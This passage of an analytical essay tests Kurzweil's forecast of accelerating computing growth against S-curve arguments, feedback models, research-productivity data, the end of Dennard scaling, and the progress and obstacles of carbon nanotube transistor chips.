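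A quantity that still looks exponential could have a sevenfold rise ahead of it or a billionfold one. Modis rules out the billionfold rise by assuming that growth cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. He compares growth below that level to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat. In his examples of American oil production and world population, growth became important at 7 to 8 percent of the ceiling, so at most a 14-fold rise remained.

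Computing contradicts this assumption. Computers already had a serious impact on business and science by 1985, yet Nordhaus's growth rates imply that their price-performance rose more than a millionfold between then and 2006. Anyone who applied Modis's rule in 1985 would have been wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

Modis's forecast for Moore's law was also too low. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold from its level at the time. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, the newest in his chart, had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 graphics chip of 2022 has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. The comparison is slightly unfair because the H100 is a different and larger kind of chip, but size explains only a small part of the gap.

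Kurzweil's reply to this kind of objection is premise 3 itself. In an answer to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil called the succession of technologies a "cascade" of S-curves. Such a chain can indeed add up to an exponential. If each technology has a ceiling *r* times higher than the one before and takes over after *τ* years, overall performance doubles on average every

T = τ × ln 2 / ln r

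years. With ceilings that rise a thousandfold every 15 years, for example, the doubling time is 1.5 years.

Modis answered that the chain itself follows a larger S-curve if each technology raises the ceiling by a smaller factor than the one before. If three successive technologies raise it a thousandfold, a hundredfold and tenfold, and nothing follows, growth stops after a millionfold increase. Modis's examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. But both have an obvious ceiling, because the number of stable elements and the size of Italy are limited. The examples show that a chain of S-curves can level off, but they don't show that computing is close to doing so.

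Modis also proposes that the small curves within a larger S-curve should get longer until its halfway point and shorter after that. In Nordhaus's data, relays lasted 5 years, vacuum tubes 19 and transistors 23, while microprocessors have been in use since 1971. By Modis's rule, these lengthening stages suggest that computing has not yet passed its halfway point. But the microprocessor stage is so long partly because nobody has found a better device than the silicon chip, which gives little reason to expect growth to continue.

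Both outcomes are mathematically possible, and the historical record isn't enough to tell which occurred. Checking whether each technology's ceiling was higher than the last by a similar factor would require knowing how good the older technologies could have become, but engineers abandoned relays, tubes and separately wired transistors before finding out.

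## What drives the growth and whether it depends on the technology

Past replacements of one hardware technology by another don't establish whether there will be a next one, so Kurzweil's forecast depends heavily on his fourth premise, that a feedback independent of any particular device drives the growth.

### The feedback model

Kurzweil put the feedback into equations in 2001 and revised them in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is price-performance, and W is the stock of knowledge about how to design and build computers. Better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster:

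V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Price-performance grows at the same rate, with a constant doubling time of ln 2 / (c₁c₂). The equations contain no term for tubes or transistors, so the model seems to justify projecting growth from one device to the next.

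Kurzweil believed that doubling times had shrunk, so he added the money N that people spend on computing and assumed that it grows exponentially. Knowledge then accumulates in proportion to N × V, the total amount of computing, rather than to what one dollar buys. Writing *a* for the growth rate of spending and combining the other constants into *k*,

dW/dt = k × e^(at) × W.

The growth rate of knowledge is now k × e^(at), which itself grows exponentially. Integrating from time zero gives

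W = W₀ × exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, and the 2005 appendix has the same solution apart from a constant factor. The 2001 essay has a different formula, of the form

V = A × (b^(ct))^(dt).

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this formula equals A × b^(cdt²), an exponential of time squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year. Kurzweil also called this formula a double exponential, but a double exponential's growth rate rises by the same percentage every year.

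The difference becomes large over a century. Suppose an exponential of time squared, counted from 1900, and a double exponential both grow by half a doubling a year in 1950 and one doubling a year in 2000. By 2100, the exponential of time squared grows by two doublings a year and the double exponential by four. Their total growth from 2000 to 2100 is 150 doublings and about 216 doublings, respectively. The mistake doesn't affect Kurzweil's projections, because he made them with a separately fitted curve that is a true double exponential.

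The appendix also has a derivation that leaves out spending. Kurzweil argued that the value of a network with *n* users grows as n × log n, since each user gains a little from every increase in its size. Applying this to knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, which also leads to a double exponential. But ln W depends on the unit used to measure knowledge, and nobody has such a unit. Depending on the unit chosen, the equation can produce strong acceleration or hardly any.

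### Does knowledge grow in proportion to computing power?

The first equation, V = c₁W, is close to a definition, because nobody can measure W except through the computers engineers build with it. The argument depends mainly on the second equation, which requires that engineers with computers twice as powerful learn twice as much in a year.

Suppose that the relationship were slightly different, with

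dW/dt = k × W^p.

Kurzweil's basic model is the case p = 1. Every series in the table starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

| Exponent p | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 194 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 1.1 | 135,000 | infinite since year 14 |

The doubling time is constant only if the exponent is exactly one. Kurzweil considered exponents above one but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The appendix does not cover exponents below one, which would make each doubling take longer than the last.

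Kurzweil thought his model was conservative because innovations multiply each other's effects instead of adding up. A better wiring method and a better processor design, for example, each raise price-performance by some factor. This is a good observation, but it means that an exponential record is not evidence that feedback caused the growth. If every innovation multiplies price-performance by the same factor, engineers who find innovations at a steady pace produce exponential growth without any help from computers. If computers also speed up the search in proportion to their power, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, as the appendix shows. This has not happened, so either computers speed up research much less than proportionally or innovations get harder to find.

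*Sustained Strong Recursion* tests the assumption by supposing that engineers at the chip maker Intel could use only computers from 1998. If knowledge grew in proportion to computing power, they would add no more transistors a year than engineers did in 1998, however much they had learned since. The essay rejects this as far too pessimistic. The assumption is just as doubtful in the reverse case. Engineers given computers from ten years in the future, but not the knowledge of how to make them, could run bigger simulations but would still have to build factories and test materials.

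A rule that Gene Amdahl of IBM worked out for parallel computers explains why. If a fraction *s* of a job cannot go any faster and the rest goes *n* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / [s + (1 − s)/n].

If computing takes up half the time of a chip project, and people, experiments and factories take up the other half, computers a thousand times faster will cut the total time by slightly less than half.

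Kurzweil's extended model also fits badly with the history of spending. By his figures, the growth rate of price-performance tripled in the 70 years or so to 2001. In the model, this requires spending on computing to have tripled too, growing by about 1.6 percent a year. The 2005 appendix puts the resources available for computing at about a trillion dollars a year. At 1.6 percent growth, spending would already have been more than $300 billion in 1930, before electronic computers existed. If spending had grown by 10 percent a year from 1950, a doubling time of two years in 1950 would have shrunk, in the model, to about six days by 2000.

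The feedback is real, however. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* gives the example of Intel. More powerful computers allow better simulations and let design software do more of the work of the hundreds of people behind each chip, yet Intel's growth slowed as it became larger. A company's size is a poor measure of how good its chips are, but the example shows that an industry can have this feedback without accelerating.

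### More researchers for the same growth

Economists use an equation much like Kurzweil's, in which a technology's growth rate equals research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. If research productivity is constant, more researchers bring faster growth, just as more spending does in his extended model.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the research effort behind Moore's law. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of college-educated men to estimate how many researchers it could have paid for. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the version published in 2020 gives the same figure. Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the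 effort should have cut the doubling time to about six weeks. Instead, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, or by half every ten years.

The factor depends on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, research effort rose only eightfold. With a broader count, it rose 26-fold. Intel's own effort rose about 350-fold, but this figure is misleading because Intel was new in 1971 and did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. Even if the growth rate of effort is halved to allow for this, effort still rose about fourfold.

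The industry kept up a steady pace by drawing more and more money and people from the rest of the economy, so the growth did not sustain itself. If research productivity keeps falling at the same rate, another 30 years of doubling every two years will need about seven and a half times as many researchers.

A new device might make progress easy again, because researchers would start with the simplest improvements. Bloom and colleagues looked for this effect in the American economy as a whole, where people keep inventing new kinds of products. They found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, so new technologies had not prevented an overall decline. This makes the effect less likely in computing but does not rule it out.

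Christopher Magee and his colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result in 2016. According to Singh and colleagues, they found that Moore's law holds even when the number of patents does not grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that Moore's law does not depend on effort. Patents are a plausible measure of effort because they tend to rise with research spending. But Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work that found fewer patents per dollar of research over time. A steady number of patents could therefore accompany a large increase in spending, so the two results are compatible. Spending is the more direct measure of what it costs to keep Moore's law going.

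### Computers that do the research

Kurzweil's second equation would be much more realistic if computers did the research themselves. The number of artificial researchers would then depend on how much computing people could buy, which is N × V in his extended model. Chip designers already use AI programs for some layout work, but these programs are far from replacing the whole research team.

Figures from Bloom and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what fully automating research could do. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times and research became 18 times harder, so each thousandfold increase in transistors made further progress almost four times harder on average. If a thousandfold increase in computing power provided a thousand times as many artificial researchers, the extra researchers would more than offset the added difficulty, and growth would accelerate.

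This calculation is the best case for feedback, but it assumes that a thousand times as many researchers do a thousand times as much useful research. Amdahl's rule applies here too, because researchers, human or machine, still have to make test chips and run them long enough to find out how they fail. A new plant also takes years to build, even if designing it takes a day. The calculation also assumes that better devices remain to be found, and adding researchers can't guarantee that.

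### Shrinking transistors and the end of Dennard scaling

Until about 2005, engineers had an unusually good recipe for improving chips. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described it in 1974. A transistor's power consumption is roughly

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V here is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose that engineers divide both the dimensions of the transistor and the voltage by a factor *s*. Its capacitance also falls by *s*, and it can switch *s* times faster. The power consumption becomes

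(C/s) × (V/s)² × (s × f) = C × V² × f / s².

The transistor also takes up 1/s² of its former area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. With *s* = 1.4, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, so it can do up to 2.8 times as much computing without getting hotter.

The recipe stopped working because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. At low voltages a transistor does not switch off completely, and the leaking current wastes power as heat. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks as before, the power per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds at around 3.5 gigahertz and used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on a chip.

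In Coyle and Hampton's data, the doubling time for the price-performance of ordinary processors more than doubled after 2005. Engineers had better computers than ever, so feedback should have sped growth up. Instead, growth slowed after they lost a particular advantage of silicon transistors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth does not depend on the device. Other causes may have contributed, but the timing of the slowdown fits the loss of that advantage.

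Dennard scaling would not apply to a device that is already the size of a molecule. Replacing silicon with such a device could bring a large gain, but engineers could not repeat it by shrinking the device's smallest parts every two years. They might pack the parts closer together or stack them, but neither automatically lowers the power each part uses. A single jump followed by slow growth would be quite different from the steady exponential growth that Kurzweil forecasts.

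### Learning from production

Manufacturers also get better at making something the more of it they make. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles:

cost = c₀ × x^(−b),

where *x* is the total number of units made so far. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, *b* is about 0.32.

When cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law predicts that costs fall exponentially too, so it fits the same data as a steady trend over time. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20 percent, and cumulative production doubles every year, costs halve every 3.1 years. The two explanations give different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production doubled only every five years, costs would take more than 15 years to halve under Wright's law.

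Singh and colleagues review the evidence for learning as a cause. Nordhaus showed in 2014 that separating learning from technical progress that would have happened anyway is a basic statistical problem, and other researchers objected that simple learning models leave out research and development. The Second World War is a useful test because governments ordered more weapons for military reasons, not because the weapons had become cheaper. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lafond and colleagues, who found that growing experience and a general trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of American military products.

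Learning would carry over to any device that companies manufacture in large numbers. A new device has an advantage at first, because its cumulative production is small and doubles quickly. But it has to compete with silicon, which has more than sixty years of production behind it. Suppose that a new device costs 100 times as much as silicon for the same computing and gets 20 percent cheaper with each doubling. Even if silicon gets no cheaper, the new device's cumulative production would have to double almost 21 times, to about 1.6 million times its initial level, before the two cost the same. Until then, buyers would need a reason other than price to choose the new device.

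### Roadmaps as targets

Some people in the industry have explained Moore's law as a plan that companies carried out. Kurzweil's 2001 essay quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals". A shared timetable is useful because a chip maker depends on many suppliers, and a finer light source can't be used until the matching mirrors and coatings are ready.

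A timetable may explain why progress was so regular, but not why it was possible. If aircraft makers agreed to double the speed of airliners every two years, they would fail almost at once. Chip engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip by making each one about 30 percent shorter and narrower, and they knew how to repeat the reduction. Targets based on Moore's law also can't explain the rapid growth between the Second World War and 1965, because Moore didn't publish his prediction until 1965.

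Companies could also set targets for a new kind of device, but the existing timetable for silicon might delay it. Suppliers plan their equipment for the next generation of silicon, so a company that wants to make something else has to develop its own tools or persuade others to do so.

### Demand and the price of factories

Chip makers can afford new factories only if sales keep growing. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises about 19 percent a year. At that rate, a new factory costs 32 times as much after twenty years, and the chip maker needs either many more customers or customers who spend more.

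Higher factory and processing costs can also cancel the benefit of smaller transistors. Chip makers process silicon in discs called wafers, and the cost per transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process doubles that number and the wafer costs the same, each transistor costs half as much. If the wafer costs 60 percent more, each transistor becomes only 20 percent cheaper. With a new process every two years, halving the cost per transistor would then take about six years, although the number of transistors per wafer would still double every two years.

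A bigger market also depends on what people can do with faster chips. If a program must do a tenth of its work one step at a time, adding processors can never make it more than ten times faster. Many scientific and AI workloads avoid much of this limit because programmers can divide the data among thousands of small processors. This made graphics chips a useful way to keep increasing performance after clock speeds stopped rising. Growth therefore depended partly on customers whose work suited the new chips.

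AI has become a major new source of demand. Spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, and the extra money pays for research and factories that might otherwise have been too expensive. Spending cannot keep rising at that pace, because two more 16-fold increases would bring it to about $61 trillion a year by mid-2031, roughly half of the world's current economic output.

In Epoch AI's data, price-performance began to grow much faster in mid-2024, while spending rose sharply. This supports Kurzweil's extended model less than it seems to, because chips take years to develop, so engineers must have done much of the work on the 2025 models before most of this money arrived. Any effect of the spending on price-performance should appear in later generations.

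Demand would carry over to a new technology more easily than shrinking components would, because most buyers do not care what their computing runs on. But buyers with urgent needs usually choose the chips they can get now, so the AI boom mostly finances better silicon. A new device would benefit mainly if silicon stopped improving while demand was still strong, or if the device could do a valuable job that silicon could not.

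### Why some technologies improve faster than others

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that the technologies researchers have measured improve at rates from 3 to 65 percent a year. One might expect these rates to be similar if progress depended on knowledge in general.

Basnet and Magee's own model relies partly on feedback. Inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, and each new idea gives them more to combine, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. Inventors would eventually run out of useful combinations, but science keeps adding new basic ideas, and better instruments in turn help science. Unlike Kurzweil, Basnet and Magee do not assume that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power.

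Two properties of a technology determine how quickly its performance improves. One is how strongly its parts affect each other. If changing one part forces engineers to redesign five others, many good ideas will be too troublesome to use. Chips have had an advantage here because circuits that process information can be more modular than machines that carry a lot of power. The other property is how performance changes with size or some other feature of the design. Some devices improve greatly when engineers make them smaller, while others, such as blast furnaces, are more economical when they are larger.

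If Basnet and Magee are right, the growing stock of ideas would carry over to a new kind of device, but the rate at which those ideas improve price-performance might change. A three-dimensional circuit could well improve more slowly than a flat one, because heat from each layer affects its neighbours and makes the parts harder to design separately. It could also improve faster if a new way of connecting the parts made them less dependent on each other, and we can't tell from silicon's past growth which would happen.

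### Can a trend be a law?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the law of accelerating returns describes past rates of progress and, unlike a law of physics, can stop holding. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they doubted that computing power would keep growing exponentially, and they also doubted that such growth would be enough to reproduce the human brain, though this second doubt does not concern hardware.

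Kurzweil replied that many good scientific laws describe the combined result of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the temperature and pressure of the gas follow precise laws. He argued that overall progress is likewise predictable, even though individual inventions and companies are not.

This is a fair answer to the claim that only a law of physics can support a forecast. But a gas behaves predictably because it contains an enormous number of molecules whose random motions largely cancel out. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and they use similar transistors and often the same suppliers. When one company has a bad year, another may make up for it, but a problem with the transistor affects all of them. That happened when the voltage stopped falling in the 2000s, and every maker of fast processors had to give up the steady rise in clock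 speeds.

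## Carbon nanotubes and molecular circuits as the next technology

Silicon transistors leak too much current at low voltages. A thinner channel would leak less, and one made from a carbon nanotube would be about a nanometre thick. Nanotubes are Kurzweil's main example for premise 5, that laboratories already have candidates to succeed the flat silicon chip.

Ray Kurzweil was right that silicon has possible successors. Engineers built a complete carbon nanotube computer in 2013, and a commercial factory has since made chips with a layer of nanotube transistors. But the largest nanotube processors have thousands of transistors, while silicon chips have billions, and circuits made from single molecules are much further behind.

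### Why some nanotubes are metallic

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms arranged in hexagons, rolled into a seamless cylinder. Single-walled tubes are 0.4 to 3 nanometres wide, according to Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *High-Performance Carbon Nanotube Electronic Devices*. The sheet can roll up at many angles, and two whole numbers, *n* and *m*, identify each one. They count the steps along two directions of the hexagonal pattern that lead once around the tube and back to the starting atom. They also fix the tube's diameter in nanometres:

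d = 0.246 × √(n² + nm + m²) / π.

A (6,5) tube, for example, is about 0.75 nanometres wide.

The same two numbers determine whether the tube conducts like a metal. An electron behaves as a wave that must line up with itself after one trip around the tube, so only certain wavelengths fit. In flat graphene, electrons with one particular wavelength can carry current without first gaining energy. The tube is metallic if that wavelength fits around it. Otherwise, electrons must cross an energy gap to carry current, and the tube is a semiconductor.

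Over one trip around the tube, the special wave advances by

2π(n − m) / 3,

so it fits exactly when n − m is divisible by 3. A (6,5) tube is therefore a semiconductor, while a (9,6) tube is metallic, apart from a tiny gap caused by its curvature. If all combinations are equally common, a third of the tubes will be metallic, which is roughly what growers get.

### What a thinner channel gains

A nanotube transistor has the same parts as a silicon one. Current flows from a source to a drain through a channel, and an insulated gate controls the flow. One or more nanotubes replace the silicon in the channel.

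More current makes a circuit faster, because each transistor has to charge the gate of the next. A thinner channel saves energy, because the gate can shut it off with a smaller voltage. IEEE Spectrum's *How We'll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand* compares this to stopping the water in a hose with your foot, which is easier if the hose is thin. In silicon the two goals conflict, because the surfaces of a very thin channel slow the charges. A nanotube has no loose bonds on its surface, so charges move through it quickly.

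Silicon channels stop working well at a length of about 10 nanometres, according to Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three-dimensional* (2017). In 2017, a team at Peking University made a nanotube transistor with a 5-nanometre gate that still switched off sharply. Engineers measure this sharpness by the subthreshold swing *S*, the change in gate voltage that cuts the current tenfold. Cutting the current by a factor *F* takes a voltage change of

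S × log₁₀ F.

In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, *S*, the gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold, cannot be less than 60 millivolts. Zhang and colleagues report 73 millivolts for the 5-nanometre nanotube device and 85 for a silicon transistor of the same size. Cutting the current 100,000-fold therefore takes 365 millivolts with the nanotube and 425 with silicon.

Nanotube transistors can also carry useful currents at a supply voltage of 0.4 volts instead of 0.7, which would cut the energy of each switching operation by about two thirds. But nanotubes have a smaller energy gap than silicon, 0.4 to 0.7 electronvolts compared with 1.1, which makes it harder to stop leakage completely.

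Engineers often combine speed and energy use in the energy-delay product, which is the energy an operation uses multiplied by the time it takes. Si, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Road map for, and technical challenges of, carbon-nanotube integrated circuit technology*, simulated a loop of 101 switches and found that nanotubes reduced this product 30-fold compared with silicon transistors of the 5-nanometre generation. If speed and energy use improved equally, the circuit would be about 5.5 times faster. At the recent doubling time of 1.7 years, that speedup equals about four years of price-performance growth, if nanotube chips cost no more than silicon ones.

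Theoretical studies cited by Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit for nanotube gates at about 5 nanometres, so switching from 10-nanometre silicon channels to nanotubes would let engineers halve the length only once.

### Why nanotube circuits can be built in layers

Making silicon transistors requires adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, and heating the silicon above 1,000 °C to activate them. This heat would destroy any circuits already on the chip. Manufacturers who want several layers of silicon circuits therefore usually make them on separate chips and join the chips afterwards, which limits how many wires can run between the layers.

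Nanotubes also need heat to grow, typically more than 800 °C, but engineers can grow them off the chip and then transfer them at about 200 °C or deposit them from a liquid. This lets them build transistors on top of finished circuits and connect the layers with much finer wires.

The main benefit of layering is that memory can sit directly above the circuits that use it. Processors use much of their time and energy moving data to and from memory on other chips, millimetres or centimetres away. Layering can shorten that distance even if nanotube transistors are no better than silicon ones.

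### Metallic tubes in a billion-transistor chip

A gate cannot turn off a metallic tube, so a transistor that contains one keeps leaking current and may give the wrong result. The Stanford engineers who built the 2013 computer burned these tubes away. They used the gates to turn off the semiconducting tubes and then applied a high voltage, so only the metallic tubes carried current and overheated. This removed more than 99.99 percent of the metallic tubes and less than 1 percent of the semiconducting ones.

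Other groups sort the tubes before putting them on a chip. They mix the tubes with a polymer that binds mainly to the semiconducting ones, then extract those, repeating the process if necessary. Zhang and colleagues report purities of up to 99.99995 percent. Tubes grown directly on a surface are much less pure. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Holistic Design of Catalysts Tailored for Semiconducting Carbon Nanotube Growth* (2025) describes a test of 356 transistors with three or four tubes each. Fifteen contained a metallic tube, which implies a purity of 98.6 percent.

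For a chip with *N* transistors, *k* tubes in each and a semiconducting fraction *p*, the expected number of metallic tubes is

N × k × (1 − p).

The 2019 processor from MIT contained about 680 tubes per transistor. A competitive chip would need much smaller transistors. A transistor 25 nanometres wide, with 200 tubes per micrometre of width, would have only five. The table shows how many metallic tubes would be in a chip with a billion transistors of either kind.

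| Semiconducting purity | 680 tubes per transistor | 5 tubes per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7%, as grown | 227 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 99.99% | 68 million | 500,000 |
| 99.9999% | 680,000 | 5,000 |
| 99.999999% | 6,800 | 50 |

Smaller transistors contain fewer metallic tubes, but each metallic tube leaks a larger share of the transistor's full current. If all the tubes carry similar currents, one metallic tube among 680 leaks less than a five-hundredth of the full current, while one among five leaks a fifth.

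Estimates of the purity needed for nanotube chips vary widely. According to *Nanoscale Patterning of Carbon Nanotubes*, IBM calculated that the chips need purity above 99.9999 percent to beat the best existing semiconductors. Hills, Lau and colleagues (2019), in *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors*, give 99.999999 percent for large circuits of ordinary design, but they found a way to use nanotubes of 99.99 percent purity.

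A metallic tube disrupts some circuits more than others. Logic gates, the small circuits that perform steps such as AND and OR, pass signals to each other, and some pairs of gates tolerate a weakened signal better than others. The MIT team simulated the possible pairs and made the design software use only the robust ones. This lets a chip work with metallic tubes in it, although the tubes still waste some power.

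### Packing and aligning the tubes

One nanotube carries too little current for a fast circuit, so a transistor needs many side by side. Si and colleagues say it needs 100 to 200 tubes per micrometre. The 2013 computer used arrays with only 1 to 10 per micrometre.

In 2020, researchers at Peking University reached this density by slowly pulling a wafer out of a liquid containing purified tubes. The tubes gathered at the liquid's surface and settled in rows where it met the wafer. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Density Horizontal Arrays of Single-Chirality Carbon Nanotubes*, improved the method by mixing two liquids. One evaporates faster near the edge and leaves liquid with a higher surface tension, which draws more liquid and tubes towards the edge. This gave 100 to 200 tubes per micrometre, with an average misalignment of 9 degrees. It also worked for tubes that all had nearly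 the same structure.

These results are close to the targets for 3-nanometre chips listed by Zhang and colleagues, which include more than 300 tubes per micrometre and misalignment below 7 degrees. But average density is a poor measure of how evenly the tubes are spaced. When tubes touch, they partly shield each other from the gate. In 2024, researchers who examined Peking University's arrays under an electron microscope found that only 9 percent of the tubes were ideally arranged, while 46 percent were in bundles. Further manufacturing steps raised the bundled share to 60 percent, because the metal and insulating layers shrank and dragged tubes sideways.

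### Connecting a tube to a wire

Even a perfect connection between a nanotube and a metal has some resistance, because electrons have only a few paths through the narrow tube. The minimum for a whole tube is about 6.45 kilohms. Ordinary contacts, in which metal lies along the side of the tube, typically give 10 to 15 kilohms, but a side contact only 20 nanometres long can have a resistance of 90 kilohms.

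Tubes side by side share the current. If each has resistance *r* and there are *D* of them per micrometre, the resistance of a transistor one micrometre wide is

r / D.

Under the industry's roadmap, the resistance of a transistor one micrometre wide should be below 232 ohms after 2031, with contacts about 18 nanometres long. At 10 to 15 kilohms per tube, 43 to 65 tubes per micrometre would be enough. At 90 kilohms, the transistor would need almost 390. Shrinking the contacts raises the resistance of each tube, so it also makes the packing problem harder.

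IBM researchers made a better contact by bonding molybdenum to the ends of the tube. A contact 10 nanometres long had a resistance of only about 36 kilohms, which lowers the required density to about 155 tubes per micrometre. But the bonding needed 850 °C at first, and still needed 650 °C after the team added cobalt. That is far too hot for a chip with finished circuits underneath, so chipmakers cannot yet combine IBM's contact with layering. A newer design avoids the heating step by having the metal touch both the side and the end of the tube, but it requires more precise manufacturing.

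### Making both types of transistor

CMOS circuits pair p-type and n-type transistors, which respond to opposite gate voltages. Researchers made good p-type nanotube transistors with palladium contacts in 2003 and good n-type ones with scandium contacts in 2007, but scandium oxidises easily and cannot withstand some of the hotter steps in chip production. *Carbon nanomaterials for electronics, optoelectronics, photovoltaics, and sensing* (2014) still called stable n-type devices a significant challenge.

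The MIT team solved this well enough for its 2019 processor by combining platinum contacts for p-type transistors and titanium contacts for n-type with an oxide coating that adjusts the transistor's behaviour. A Stanford group later used aluminium nitride on dense arrays instead. In 2024, its transistors of both types carried more than 0.3 milliamps per micrometre at one volt. The best p-type transistors carry several times as much, but for a CMOS circuit it matters more that the two types are well matched.

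### Variation between transistors

The slowest and leakiest transistors limit a chip's performance, so a good average is not enough. *Rapid Co-optimization of Processing and Circuit Design to Overcome Carbon Nanotube Variations* (2015) lists five ways nanotube transistors differ: tube type, density, diameter, alignment and doping. Diameter matters because wider tubes have smaller energy gaps, so a transistor with tubes of different diameters does not turn on all at once.

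Tube density becomes a bigger problem as transistors get smaller. If tubes landed at random, the number in each transistor would typically vary by about 4 percent when the average was 680, and by 45 percent when the average was five. At that lower average, about 0.7 percent of transistors would contain no tube, so a chip with a billion transistors would have almost 7 million that didn't work. Modern aligned arrays are more regular than this, but the example shows why uniform spacing matters as much as average density.

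The insulator around the tubes also causes variation. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single trapped charge can change the current in a nanotube transistor by 60 percent or more, compared with about 5 percent in silicon. Imperfections in the insulator also weaken the gate's control. In 2024, engineers at the chip maker TSMC built transistors from dense arrays that carried a record current for nanotubes, but their subthreshold swing was 135 millivolts, far worse than the 73 millivolts of the single-tube device from 2017. Arrays therefore still lack much of the theoretical advantage of a single tube. Researchers are still looking for remedies. In *Boosting carbon nanotube transistors through γ-ray irradiation*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried exposing finished transistors to gamma rays.

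### Nanotube chips from 2013 to 2024

The first complete nanotube computer, built at Stanford in 2013, had 178 transistors containing more than 30,000 tubes. All the transistors were p-type, and the computer handled one bit at a time. It ran at one kilohertz, partly because the team had attached probes throughout the circuit. Its only instruction included a condition, which is enough to carry out any calculation given sufficient memory. The computer showed that nanotube transistors could work together, but its speed gave almost no indication of how fast they could be.

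In 2017, Max Shulaker, who had helped build that computer, and his colleagues at Stanford and MIT made a layered chip with more than 2 million nanotube transistors and more than 1 million memory cells. About a million transistors in the top layer served as gas sensors. Each sensor wrote its reading to a memory cell directly below it. Another million transistors, in a layer below the memory, ran a program that identified the gas. Ordinary silicon circuits at the bottom connected the chip to other equipment. The chip could distinguish nitrogen and the vapours of lemon juice, vinegar, rubbing alcohol and beer.

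This chip comes closest to Kurzweil's idea of circuits that fill a volume. But half its transistors were sensors, and the university's equipment could not make transistors smaller than a micrometre, about ten times the size of those in industrial laboratories. It demonstrated a way to connect layers rather than a dense or fast computer.

MIT's 2019 carbon nanotube processor had 14,702 transistors, including both n-type and p-type, on a chip about 7 millimetres wide. It handled 16 bits at a time and ran standard 32-bit instructions, including a program that printed "Hello, world!" Zhang and colleagues give its clock speed as only 10 kilohertz.

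The MIT team also tested 14,400 separate logic gates, containing 57,600 transistors, and every gate worked. This is an excellent result, but the sample is too small to show that a commercial chip would work. Even if one gate in 4,800 were faulty, a sample of this size would contain no faults about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, about 52,000 of the 250 million similar gates in a billion-transistor chip would fail.

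Peking University concentrated on speed. In 2020, its researchers connected five switches in a loop so that each kept reversing the next. For *N* switches with a delay of *τ* each, such a ring oscillates at a frequency of

1 / (2Nτ).

The ring reached 8.06 gigahertz with a delay of 12.4 picoseconds per switch, faster than commercial silicon circuits with transistors of similar size. A processor built from these switches would run more slowly because its signals must pass through more of them in each clock cycle. The longest path in MIT's processor had 86 logic stages, and a signal would take more than a nanosecond to pass through 86 of Peking University's switches, which would limit the clock to less than one gigahertz.

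In 2024, Peking University researchers built a small AI accelerator from 3,000 nanotube transistors. It multiplied and added 2-bit numbers in a grid of units that passed results to their neighbours. It recognised handwritten digits with 88 percent accuracy while using 295 microwatts. In simulations, an 8-bit version made with 180-nanometre technology performed a trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's H100, which has far smaller transistors, is rated at almost three times that.

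The next table compares these chips with silicon chips of about the same date.

| Nanotube chip | Transistors | Silicon chip | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford computer, 2013 | 178 | Intel Poulson, 2012 | 3.1 billion |
| Layered gas sensor, 2017 | over 2 million | Nvidia V100, 2017 | 21 billion |
| MIT processor, 2019 | 14,702 | Nvidia A100, 2020 | 54 billion |
| Peking University accelerator, 2024 | 3,000 | Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 208 billion |

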